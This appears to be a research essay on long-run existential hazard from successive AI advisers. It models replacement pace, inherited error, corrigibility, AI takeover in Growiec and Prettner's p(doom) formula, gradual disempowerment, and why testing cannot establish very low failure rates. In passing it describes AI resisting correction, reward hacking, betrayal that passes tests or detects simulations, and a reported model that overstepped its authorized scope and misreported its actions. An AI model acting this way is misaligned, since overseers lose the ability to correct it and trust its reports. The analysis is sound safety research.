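Error correction and spending on safety could push the adviser hazard towards zero, but some processes stop it from falling and others make it rise. Civilization has to replace its advisers from time to time, and each replacement could go wrong. AI-run growth may have side effects that build up while the AI's aims stay fixed. People may also lose the ability to recover when advice fails.

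### New generations of advisers

Suppose each new generation of advisers has a 0.01% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If civilization installs G generations per century, the hazard per century is

1 − 0.9999ᴳ.

With a new generation every 20 years, the hazard is 0.05% per century. It rises to about 1% with a new generation every year and about 11% with one every month. The chance of surviving 100 centuries is 95% with replacement every 20 years, 37% with yearly replacement and about six in a million with monthly replacement.

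If each replacement carries the same risk, the hazard stays constant while the pace of replacement is steady and rises if the pace quickens. Suppose the first generation serves for a year, and each later one serves for 10% less time than the one before until replacement becomes monthly. That takes 24 generations, or about nine years, and raises the hazard from 1% to 11% per century.

AI is already speeding up the development of AI. The AI safety nonprofit METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other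 companies' models are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, less than a year away.

These figures measure progress in capability, not the number of generations or the risk in each. If twice the progress meant twice as many replacements, each with the same risk, a hazard of 1% per century would become 2%. Outsiders also have limited means of checking the pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated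 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Slowing the succession

People can choose to replace their advisers less often. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before letting a new frontier model help improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen. Amodei thinks models cannot yet build their successors without human help but may soon be able to.

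Amodei proposes the wait for the present stage of AI development, but the same rule could apply to a permanent succession of advisers. If each model builds the next and has to wait 60 days before starting, there can be at most about 609 generations per century. If each generation carries a 0.01% risk, the hazard would be at most about 6% per century. A 90-day wait would lower that limit to 4%, and a 14-day wait would raise it to 23%.

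A wait slows development less than this suggests, because research can continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the proposal into the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days far too short. He supposes that a self-improving series of models might need only six more generations to reach a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days.

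The risk of each replacement matters as much as how often replacements happen. Monthly replacement at a risk of 0.001% is about as dangerous as yearly replacement at 0.01%. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI carries "some fixed, random probability of disaster" and argues that good choices can make the risks very small, though never zero. Very small risks could allow a long future even with a succession of advisers. With yearly replacement and a one-in-a-million risk each time, the hazard is 0.01% per century and civilization's expected lifetime is about 10,000 centuries.

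How much work that would take is disputed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that getting the risk very low would require many years of slower development. Lifland thinks it would probably also require an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

### Errors that pass to the next generation

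The calculation so far treats each generation as a fresh and independent risk. But if advisers help to build their successors, they can pass on their own mistakes. Let e(t) be the share of important decisions in which generation t pursues aims that its users would reject. A simple model of inheritance is

e(t + 1) = k × e(t) + noise.

Here k is the factor by which inherited error shrinks or grows at each replacement, and the noise is the new error added in each generation.

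If k is below 1, the error settles at a floor of noise/(1 − k). With 0.1 percentage points of new error each generation, the floor is 0.2% for k = 0.5, 1% for k = 0.9 and 10% for k = 0.99. Inherited correction by itself therefore gives a constant hazard. For the error to disappear, the noise must also fall to zero. The errors of all generations then add up to (initial error + total noise)/(1 − k), which is finite if the total noise is finite.

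If k is exactly 1, each generation of advisers inherits the old errors unchanged and adds new ones. If each generation adds 0.1 percentage points, an error of 1% reaches 100% after 990 generations, at which point the advisers' aims are wrong in every important decision. If k is above 1, each generation magnifies the errors it inherits. With k = 1.1, a 1% error passes 100% in about 49 generations even without noise. That takes about half a century if the advisers are replaced yearly and about four years if they are replaced monthly.

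### Whether advisers would correct their successors

The best-known argument for a k below 1 comes from *Corrigibility* (2017), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A corrigible system lets people correct mistakes in its aims. Christiano uses the word broadly, for systems that help people find out whether they built the right AI, stay informed about what it does and remain in control of it.

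Christiano argues that an ordinary agent prefers to build agents that share its own preferences. If those preferences are a distorted version of what its overseer wants, the distortion persists or gets worse, so k is 1 or higher. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences. It may understand those preferences only roughly, but it knows the overseer would like the next system to understand them better. Each generation then passes on a smaller error than it inherited. Christiano calls the starting points from which this works a broad basin of attraction.

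The argument depends on why the system accepts correction. Christiano warns that if it does so only because correction serves long-term values it shares with its users, a slight difference in values would turn the system and its users into adversaries. He therefore prefers systems that act on people's short-term preferences, including the preference that the system switch off when someone presses the button. A system doesn't need a very accurate model of people to predict that they want this, or that they dislike being misled. More capable systems should find such predictions easier, so this part of the argument gets stronger over time.

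Christiano calls the case informal and accepts several limits to it. Corrigibility protects against gradual drift only if no single change destroys the corrigibility itself, and some changes that look small would. He also concedes that a system that has learned corrigible reasoning can still fail in unfamiliar conditions.

With a threshold, the inheritance model can represent the danger of large changes. Suppose k is 0.9 while the error is below 10% and 1.1 above that, and each generation adds 0.1 points of noise. The error normally sits at 1%. If a bad update adds five points, the excess halves within seven generations. If it adds ten points, the error passes the threshold and exceeds 100% 23 generations later. Two five-point shocks in consecutive generations also push it past the threshold. Christiano's ravine therefore replaces slow drift with rare, separate accidents, which is an improvement.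 But if such an accident has a constant 0.01% chance per generation, the hazard is the same as in the simple succession model.

Correction also has to work for every kind of error. Suppose a 1% error consists of 100 kinds of equal size, and each replacement reduces 99 of them by a tenth and increases the last by a tenth. The total falls for 23 generations, to less than a fifth of its starting level, and engineers would have good reason to think the method worked. After 49 generations the total is above 1% again, and after 97 the one growing error passes 100%. Christiano answers that designers should restrict the likely successors to the region where errors shrink. This seems possible in principle, since updates do not change a system in random directions, but designers would first have to know which errors grow.

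Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, describes the basin as an abstract way of thinking about repeated engineering, in which people test a system, understand the problems they find and design fixes. Corrigibility matters because systems without it generally have an incentive to interfere with that work. On this description, making k less than 1 requires both a system that accepts correction and tests that reveal the error. Those tests may be falling behind, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

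Christiano discusses another concern, which he attributes to the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then develop extreme behaviour when it reconsiders the same principle once it is more intelligent. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a principle it would reconsider. If Yudkowsky is right, k could stay well below 1 for many generations and then jump above 1.

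Some advisers may have to resist correction to do their job. A reader commenting on *Corrigibility* points out that an AI enforcing a treaty between two parties cannot be corrigible by either of them. The AI police that Shulman expects to keep the peace would be such a system. The reader imagines making the enforcer answerable to a judiciary, but adds that constructing the judiciary raises the same problem.

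### Side effects and locked-in aims

An AI can also become dangerous without any change in its aims if the world changes around it. The April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)* therefore separates alignment from corrigibility. Growiec and Prettner define transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They call it aligned if its goals are compatible with long-run human flourishing, and corrigible if those goals adapt to new information and remain stable as the AI improves itself. Christiano's systems let people correct them, whereas Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that has already taken over the main decisions and so has to correct itself.

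They combine the requirements in a formula for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The chance that transformative AI arrives within a given period is p₁, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. After a takeover, p₃ is the chance that it is misaligned from the start, and p₄ is the chance that an initially aligned AI is not corrigible. If all four are 50%, p(doom) is about 19%, and a third of that comes from AI that was aligned at first. If the takeover is certain and p₃ and p₄ are both 10%, p(doom) is again 19%, but almost half of it comes from AI that was aligned at first. Jones's model of AI as a single gamble leaves out this delayed risk.

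The formula gives a total probability, not a hazard rate. For the hazard rate, Growiec and Prettner use their scenario of an AI whose values become fixed too early, so that it does nothing about the side effects of growth. These could include a growing danger of nuclear war or engineered pathogens, pollution that damages people's bodies, and people losing purpose and social ties in a world that runs without them. The misadvice becomes betrayal once people discover the harm and the AI resists having its aims changed.

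In the version without an upper limit, the annual hazard is

m(t) = ε × log C(t),

where C is consumption relative to the subsistence level and ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard. If consumption starts at subsistence and grows at a constant rate g, the hazard after t years is εgt. The chance of surviving t years is e^(−εgt²/2), the chance of surviving forever is zero, and the expected lifespan is

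√(π / (2εg)).

With ε = 0.0001 and growth of 30% a year, the hazard reaches 0.3% a year after a century. Humanity has an 86% chance of surviving the first century and a 2% chance of surviving the first five, with an expected lifespan of about 229 years. Growth of 3% a year would extend this to about 724 years, so growing ten times faster divides the expected lifespan by a little more than three.

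The version with an upper limit uses

m(t) = m̄ × (1 − e^(−ζ(C(t) − 1))),

where m̄ is the highest value the hazard can approach and ζ sets how quickly it gets there. Growiec and Prettner use ζ = 0.00005. If consumption starts at subsistence and grows at 30% a year, the hazard reaches half of its ceiling after about 32 years and then soon levels off. Extinction is still certain eventually, but the expected lifespan is slightly more than 1/m̄. A ceiling of 0.01% a year gives about 10,000 years, much like a constant adviser hazard of 1% per century.

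Limits on growth would also make the unbounded hazard level off. Suppose ε = 0.0001 and consumption stops growing at a billion times the subsistence level, which it reaches after about 69 years of 30% growth. The hazard then stays at 0.2% a year, or 19% per century, which is as high as in the time of perils.

A more basic objection is that an AI with fixed aims can still change its beliefs. If its aim is human welfare and it learns that a pollutant is killing people, it can cut the pollution without changing that aim. The danger Growiec and Prettner describe is most plausible when the AI's aims are incomplete. If its measure of welfare counts consumption but not people's control over their own lives, evidence that people are losing control will not change what it does.

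### How much hazard a planner would accept

Growiec and Prettner also ask when a benevolent planner would choose to develop transformative AI. Their main case assumes a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% a year, and growth of 30% a year with AI against 1.75% without it. The planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the only risk of extinction were at the moment of takeover, the planner would accept it only if it were below 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but the paper's table and summary give 0.28%.) If the AI also had a 0.003% chance of causing immediate extinction, and a lack of corrigibility would lead to extinction after 50 years, the planner would develop it only if the chance that it was not corrigible were below 1.2%.

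The planner would forgo AI altogether if the hazard rose without limit, unless ε were practically zero. With the bounded hazard, the highest ceiling the planner would accept is about 0.0088% a year, or 0.9% per century. Permanent advisers with a hazard of 1% per century would slightly exceed that ceiling.

These thresholds are so low because, at this level of risk aversion, richer people gain little from further consumption. In the main case, the future without AI already provides 99.7% of the welfare of a future with perfectly safe AI. With logarithmic utility, where extra consumption keeps more of its value, the planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction, or a hazard ceiling of 1.7% a year (about 81% per century). The planner would also accept the unbounded hazard with ε as high as 0.00087, which implies an expected lifespan of less than 80 years.

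More patient planners also accept less risk. If the discount rate is 0.2% instead of 3%, and risk aversion is again 1.5, the highest acceptable ceiling drops to about 0.016% per century. A planner who doesn't discount the future at all would reject any AI that makes eventual extinction certain, as long as humanity could otherwise survive forever.

The comparison also assumes that a world without transformative AI carries no existential risk, which is the opposite of the time of perils hypothesis. If AI advisers instead removed a background risk of 20% per century, the planner in the main case would accept an adviser hazard of up to roughly 21%, because this planner gains little from faster growth and cares almost entirely about which path is safer. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that AI might lower other risks, for example by designing vaccines or enforcing disarmament, but they consider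 it unclear whether it would lower or raise them. They also think the danger from unsafe AI is several orders of magnitude greater than the risks it could remove. They base this judgment on expert guesses about p(doom), which range from almost zero to almost one.

If nobody can stop AI development, the same reasoning supports a great deal of safety work. Even the planner with logarithmic utility would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

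### When nobody can manage without the advisers

An adviser's failure does more harm if people have nothing to fall back on. Growiec and Prettner give the extreme case of an AI that stops working. It might modify itself to collect its reward without doing anything useful, or switch itself off because it expects the future to be bad. By then people no longer understand the technology around them and cannot run the factories or computers without the AI. They have to rebuild with their own labour, perhaps at a primitive level and during violent conflict. Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on what people can still do when the AI stops.

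The adviser hazard is the chance of a serious failure multiplied by the chance that people cannot recover from it. Suppose serious failures happen in one century in ten. If people recover from 99% of them, the hazard is 0.1% per century, and civilization has a 99% chance of surviving ten centuries. Now suppose the advisers remain just as reliable, but the chance of recovery falls by a tenth of its value each century. By the tenth century the hazard is above 6%, and the chance of surviving all ten centuries is only 70%.

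Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how people could lose both their fallback and their influence without a sudden takeover. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought to function, which creates an incentive to keep people alive, educated and fairly content. In the United States, pay for labour equals about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%.

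AI could weaken people's influence over both employers and governments. A strike has little force if the employer can run the business with AI. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their work. Training for a job also becomes a poor investment once people expect AI to take over that job, so human skills may start to disappear before AI is good enough to replace them.

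Losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Kulveit and colleagues think people might remain rich for a while as their share of economic power shrinks. In the worst case, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems would outbid them. Past regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they depended on people, but an economy that runs on AI labour might not collapse.

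People as a whole could lose control of the result even if every adviser gave its own client sound advice and pursued exactly the aims that client wanted. This makes the danger hard to classify as either misadvice or betrayal. For example, companies that follow advice to automate may prosper while those that ignore it fail, which leads more companies to automate even as people collectively lose control. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this loss of control, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

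The decline could stop for several reasons. People who own shares in AI companies would receive some of the profits, and governments could distribute more. Voters can protect institutions that their economy no longer needs, just as they already support many people who cannot work. Good advisers might also warn people early and help them negotiate limits. These remedies are easiest to adopt while people still have influence, so starting late is more dangerous here than with most other policies.

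A civilization can also preserve its ability to recover. It could keep human experts and simple tools in reserve, store food, and regularly switch off some of its advisers to see what breaks. Small failures would provide some of the same practice. Even if people do none of this, losing a fallback can raise the hazard only until every serious failure is fatal, a ceiling of 10% per century in the example. If the advisers meanwhile become more reliable without limit, the hazard eventually falls again.

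### Steady and rising hazards compared

The next table applies the Time of Perils model to examples of these processes, with a 20% risk in each of two perilous centuries and a value of v for every century. The inherited-error example uses yearly replacement, an initial error of 1%, and a chance of catastrophe in each generation equal to one hundredth of the error. The last column gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

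| Process | Hazard after the perils | Expected centuries after the perils | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly replacement at 0.01% risk | Steady at 1% per century | 99 | 1.6v |
| Inherited error with k = 0.9 and 0.1 points of noise | Steady at 1% per century | 99 | 1.6v |
| Side effects with a ceiling of 0.01% a year | Rises to 1% per century, then steady | 100 | 1.6v |
| Gradual loss of fallback | Rises from 0.1% towards 10% per century | 16 | 0.3v |
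| Replacement speeding up from yearly to monthly | Rises from 1% to 11% per century, then steady | 8 | 0.2v |
| Side effects without a ceiling, ε = 0.0001 and 30% growth | Rises as long as growth continues | 1.8 | 0.06v |
| Inherited error with k = 1.1 and no noise | Rises from 0.01% to 1% a year within 49 years | 0.8 | 0.05v |

Yearly replacement, accelerating replacement and both examples of inherited error start with a 0.01% risk from the first generation, but their expected futures range from 99 centuries to less than one. The gradual-loss example has an expected future of 16 centuries, which would have been 999 if the fallback had stayed as good as it was at the start.

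A rise does less damage if people reverse it in time. Suppose k is 1.1 for the first 20 generations, and engineers then find a way to reduce it to 0.9, with the usual 0.1 points of noise. The error peaks at 6.7% and returns towards 1%, and the episode reduces the expected future by about 1%. If the correction comes after 40 generations, the error peaks at 45% and the reduction is about 8%. This assumes that advisers with an error of 45% would still let the engineers correct them.

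## What measured AI failure rates can and cannot show

All the adviser hazards used so far are assumptions. Researchers have estimated hazard rates for AI in one setting, using the success rates of AI agents on tasks of different lengths. Those hazard rates are per minute of work, and the failures are ordinary mistakes, not catastrophes.

### A half-life for AI agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) used data from METR, whose researchers gave AI agents 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning. METR measured a task's length by how long people took to do it, and estimated the length at which each agent succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, that length was 59 minutes.

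Ord showed that a simple model fits these results roughly as well as METR's own curve. The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. An agent that succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks would then succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks, so its 50% task length works like a radioactive half-life. The failure rate may be constant because long tasks are chains of smaller ones that must all succeed, and agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

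The model also predicts 80% success on tasks about a third as long as the half-life, and 99% success on tasks about one seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predicted task length for 80% success is 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, a difference Ord considers within the margin of error.

Ord called the evidence suggestive and asked for a formal statistical comparison. People already seemed to depart from the model. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, their success rate would have fallen to 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%.

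### A failure rate that declines

The researcher Gus Hamilton then refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last. It gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

S(t) = e^(−(λt)^k).

The parameter λ sets the general level of the failure rate, or hazard, and the shape parameter k determines how it changes during the task. The hazard is proportional to t^(k − 1). If k is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is above 1, it rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If k is below 1, it falls, so an agent that has been working for a long time is less likely to fail in the next minute than one that has just started.

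Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the hazard falls by 24% whenever the elapsed task time doubles. The table shows the effect for an agent or person who succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks.

| Task length | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 (many AI agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
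| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the hazard probably declines. He was convinced by the fact that k was significantly below 1 for every model. He did not find the better fit decisive, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He also noted that k had changed little as models improved. Progress had come from lower values of λ, which reduce the hazard by the same factor throughout a task.

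The data provide little evidence about very high reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a logistic curve, which fits about as well as the Weibull. Hamilton found that each curve was the better fit for seven models. But the task length for 99% success is twenty times shorter under the Weibull curve than under the logistic, and Ord concludes that nobody knows which is right. Hamilton estimates that researchers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at a failure rate of 0.01%.

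The results also cover only tasks that a computer could score and that did not require the agent to deal with other agents. In some other fields, how long a task takes people is a poor predictor of whether AI succeeds at it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes from its main analysis a case in which this relationship was too weak for a time horizon to mean much.

Even the decline in hazard may come from mixing easy tasks with hard ones, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote to his first essay. If half the tasks have a half-life of three hours and the other half 30 minutes, the average success rate is 52% at one hour, 35% at two and 8% at eight, close to the column for k = 0.6. The hazard within each task is constant, but the agents that complete long tasks are mostly those given easy ones.

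### From minutes to centuries

Even if a Weibull decline did apply to centuries, it would be too slow to leave any chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. With k = 0.6, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t^0.4. The exponent would have to exceed 1 for the total hazard over all time to be finite, and no value of k above zero achieves that. The decline could still delay catastrophe for a long time. If the risk in the first century is 1%, the chance of catastrophe reaches 50% after 69 centuries with a constant hazard (k = 1), about 1,160 centuries with k = 0.6 and about 93,000 with k = 0.37.

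But nothing in METR's data supports using the curve this way. METR measures human working time within a single task, starting from zero for each new task. An agent with k = 0.6 that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks has a 6% chance of completing a ten-hour task, but only a 0.1% chance of completing ten separate one-hour tasks in a row. A civilization's advisers would handle a huge number of separate tasks. If each task starts at a high hazard, surviving one century of advice does not lower the risk in the next.

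An agent in METR's tests fails when its work does not pass a check written in advance, but catastrophic advice might pass every available check and do its damage decades later. A high success rate is also weak evidence of loyalty, since a disloyal adviser could do well on ordinary tasks.

An agent that fails a test can try again, and the failure does no lasting harm, so researchers can collect as many failures as they have money for and estimate the failure rate accurately. They could not estimate the rate of existential catastrophe this way, because humanity could not recover from one and try again.

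The change from one generation of models to the next is more relevant to the long run than the change within a task. In another version of his first essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord explains that if the length of task agents can complete at any given success rate doubles every seven months, as METR's data suggested, the hazard at every point in a task must halve every seven months. Over a century, that would mean 171 halvings. A similar decline in the adviser hazard would easily keep the total risk finite, but the measured decline is for a fixed set of tasks. If people give agents tasks twice as long each time the hazard halves, the agents will fail as often per task as before.

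An AI model can become more capable without becoming more trustworthy. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan because its researchers had raised safety concerns. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behaviour. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and one on reporting its actions.

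The episode is evidence about the present rate of failure. It shows that a leading company can still train a more persistent model that is less reliable about its limits and its reports, and that tests before release can catch the problem. It offers little evidence about the long-run trend, because one model could be worse than its predecessor whether the hazard eventually disappears or keeps growing. The hazard people face also depends on which models companies release, and OpenAI held this one back.

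### How little a clean record shows

People could instead rely on AI advisers for a long time and see whether a catastrophe happens. Suppose n independent periods pass without one. The 95% upper bound on the hazard is the value of h at which the chance of such a clean record, (1 − h)ⁿ, is exactly 5%. Any higher hazard would produce so clean a record less than one time in 20. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly

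h = 3/n.

To bring the bound down to 0.01% per century, a civilization would need about 30,000 clean centuries, or three million years, which is three times as long as a typical mammalian species lasts. A hundred clean centuries would rule out only hazards above about 3% per century, and ten would rule out only those above 26%. Dividing time into shorter periods doesn't reduce the total time needed. A hazard of 0.01% per century is about one in 12 million per month, and establishing that bound takes 36 million clean months, which is also three million years.

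This calculation also assumes that the hazard is constant, and a record without catastrophes is even weaker evidence about whether the hazard is changing. If the hazard is 0.1% in every century, the chance of ten centuries without a catastrophe is 99%. If it starts at 0.1% and halves each century, the chance is 99.8%. Observing ten such centuries would barely favour one path over the other, though only the second gives humanity a chance of surviving forever.

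### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers met this problem decades ago in software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take ten billion hours on average, or 1.14 million years, which is a hazard of about 0.009% per century. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years. Human civilization can't be tested in parallel this way, because there is only one to observe.

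Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result by treating the failure rate as unknown. An observer who starts with no opinion about it and sees a program run for a time t₀ without failing should give it a chance of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for a further time t. The program is as likely as not to last as long again as it already has. Applied to advisers, the formula gives ten clean centuries an even chance of being followed by ten more, and it takes 9,999 clean centuries to be 99.99% confident of the next one. An observer can reach high confidence sooner only by starting with it. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the million hours beforehand.

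Repairing faults as they appear makes a program safer, but it doesn't remove the need for long tests. In one program that Butler and Finelli examine, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as engineers removed the first bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after the removal of 23 bugs, but the last of these would take 340,000 years of testing to find. Testing tends to find frequent faults first and leave the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. Steady improvement in AI advisers could similarly leave the rare flaws that matter most for survival.

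Running several versions of a program and taking a vote also doesn't solve the problem. If three versions run once a second and each independently fails once in a million runs, the chance that two of them fail together within an hour is about one in 90 million. Butler and Finelli note that without independence, the chance could be as high as about 1%. They describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Vaid's experiments give a further reason to doubt that AI advisers fail independently.

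Experiments can show that unreliable systems don't fail independently, but they can't establish that extremely reliable ones do. Butler and Finelli imagine software versions that fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than independence predicts. A 100-year test would probably record no joint failure.

### Evidence other than waiting

None of this proves that advisers are dangerous, and nobody has to judge them by survival alone. Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their argument but denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can show. The limit depends on the system and the other evidence about it, and each kind of evidence has its own assumptions.

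Testers can simulate decisions instead of waiting centuries for real ones. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and testers can run each in a tenth of a second, testing it to the aircraft standard takes 16 days. They thought few real-time systems would allow this, but major decisions about survival are rare enough that it could work for them. If there are a thousand such decisions per century, a hazard of 0.01% per century means one catastrophe in ten million decisions, and 30 million simulations without a catastrophe would support that figure. If each simulation took an hour, 10,000 copies of an adviser could finish in about four months.

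However, the simulated decisions would have to resemble the real ones, and the advice would have to be judged correctly. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that faster computers have made very large tests possible, but point out that the testing equipment and the standard for a correct answer then become sources of doubt. An American simulation of the missile crisis would have left out the tactical warheads, so an adviser that recommended an invasion might have passed. A test for betrayal also assumes that the adviser cannot tell a simulation from a real decision.

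Even a small doubt about the test can outweigh its result. Suppose people are 99% sure that their simulations are sound, but the true hazard would be 1% per century if the simulations were unsound. That doubt adds 0.01% to the risk they should expect in the next century, as much as the hazard they were trying to establish.

Near-misses are more common than catastrophes, so they can reveal a trend sooner. If serious but contained failures fall from 40 a decade to ten, the hazard has probably fallen too, provided that people notice near-misses equally well in both decades and the share of serious failures that end in catastrophe has not changed. Near-misses are better evidence of danger than of safety. A careful betrayal might produce none, and ten contained failures in a row leave open a chance of up to about 26% that the next failure will be catastrophic, by the same calculation as for ten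 clean centuries.

Testing components separately takes far fewer trials. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if an adviser makes a grave error and both a monitoring system and human reviewers miss it. About 300 tests of each part without a failure would bound its failure rate at 1%. If the three parts fail independently, the chance that all fail on the same decision is then at most about one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini explain that independence is doubtful even when separate teams build the parts, because some problems are harder than others, so if one part fails on a problem, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

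The record of a developer or training method is weaker evidence than it may appear. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n attempts, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a hundred generations of advisers had all met the safety standard, the next would still have about a 1% chance of failing it. This estimate depends on every generation being a similar product of the same method, an assumption Littlewood and Strigini consider optimistic even for ordinary software. It also depends on people being able to tell which generations met the standard.

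Understanding how an adviser works could support a much stronger claim, because it may show that a type of failure cannot happen. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article calls this evidence for the "probability of perfection" and describes it as useful for systems with long lives. If there is a 99% chance that an adviser is free of some flaw, the flaw has at most a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, however long the adviser is used. A test that only bounds the flaw's hazard at some level above zero cannot support such a claim.

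A proof about software applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong or incomplete. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that nobody records how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. For AI advisers, the description would have to cover their aims as well as their code, and the proof would no longer apply when a new generation replaced them.

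Combining several kinds of evidence helps, though Littlewood and Strigini (1993) did not expect a dramatic gain. They also suggested designing the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be extremely reliable. British guidelines for nuclear plants at the time did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so they added separate safety mechanisms.

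A civilization could treat its advisers the same way. If serious failures of advice still occur in one century in ten, people must recover from all but one in a thousand of them to bring the hazard down to 0.01% per century. Suppose people held sixty drills a year, switching off one region's advisers each time, and recovered every time. Within 50 years, the upper bound on the rate of failed recoveries would fall to one in a thousand. This assumes that a drill in one region resembles a failure everywhere at once, and that the advisers would not obstruct a real recovery.

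## What follows if the true risk level is unknown

Neither tests nor a clean record can show that the adviser hazard is extremely low. People may therefore have to decide how much to spend on survival without knowing whether the hazard is 1% per century or a ten-thousandth of that. Averaging the possible hazards and putting the result into the Simple Model can understate the expected future almost a thousandfold.

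### Averaging futures instead of hazards

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the total hazard after the perils is 1% per century forever, and a 10% chance that it is 0.0001%, or one in a million. The expected future is 99 centuries in the dangerous case and 999,999 in the safe one. Weighting each by its probability gives

0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 999,999 ≈ 100,089 centuries,

and the unlikely safe case accounts for 99.9% of the total. The average hazard is about 0.9%, and a constant hazard of that size gives an expected future of only 110 centuries.

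The average hazard is the right figure for the first century after the perils, but it overstates the risk in later ones. A civilization with a 1% hazard will probably be gone after a few hundred centuries, so one that survives longer is probably a safe one. When the hazard is uncertain in this way, the chance of lasting a billion years is about 4.5 in a million, compared with effectively zero at a constant 0.9%.

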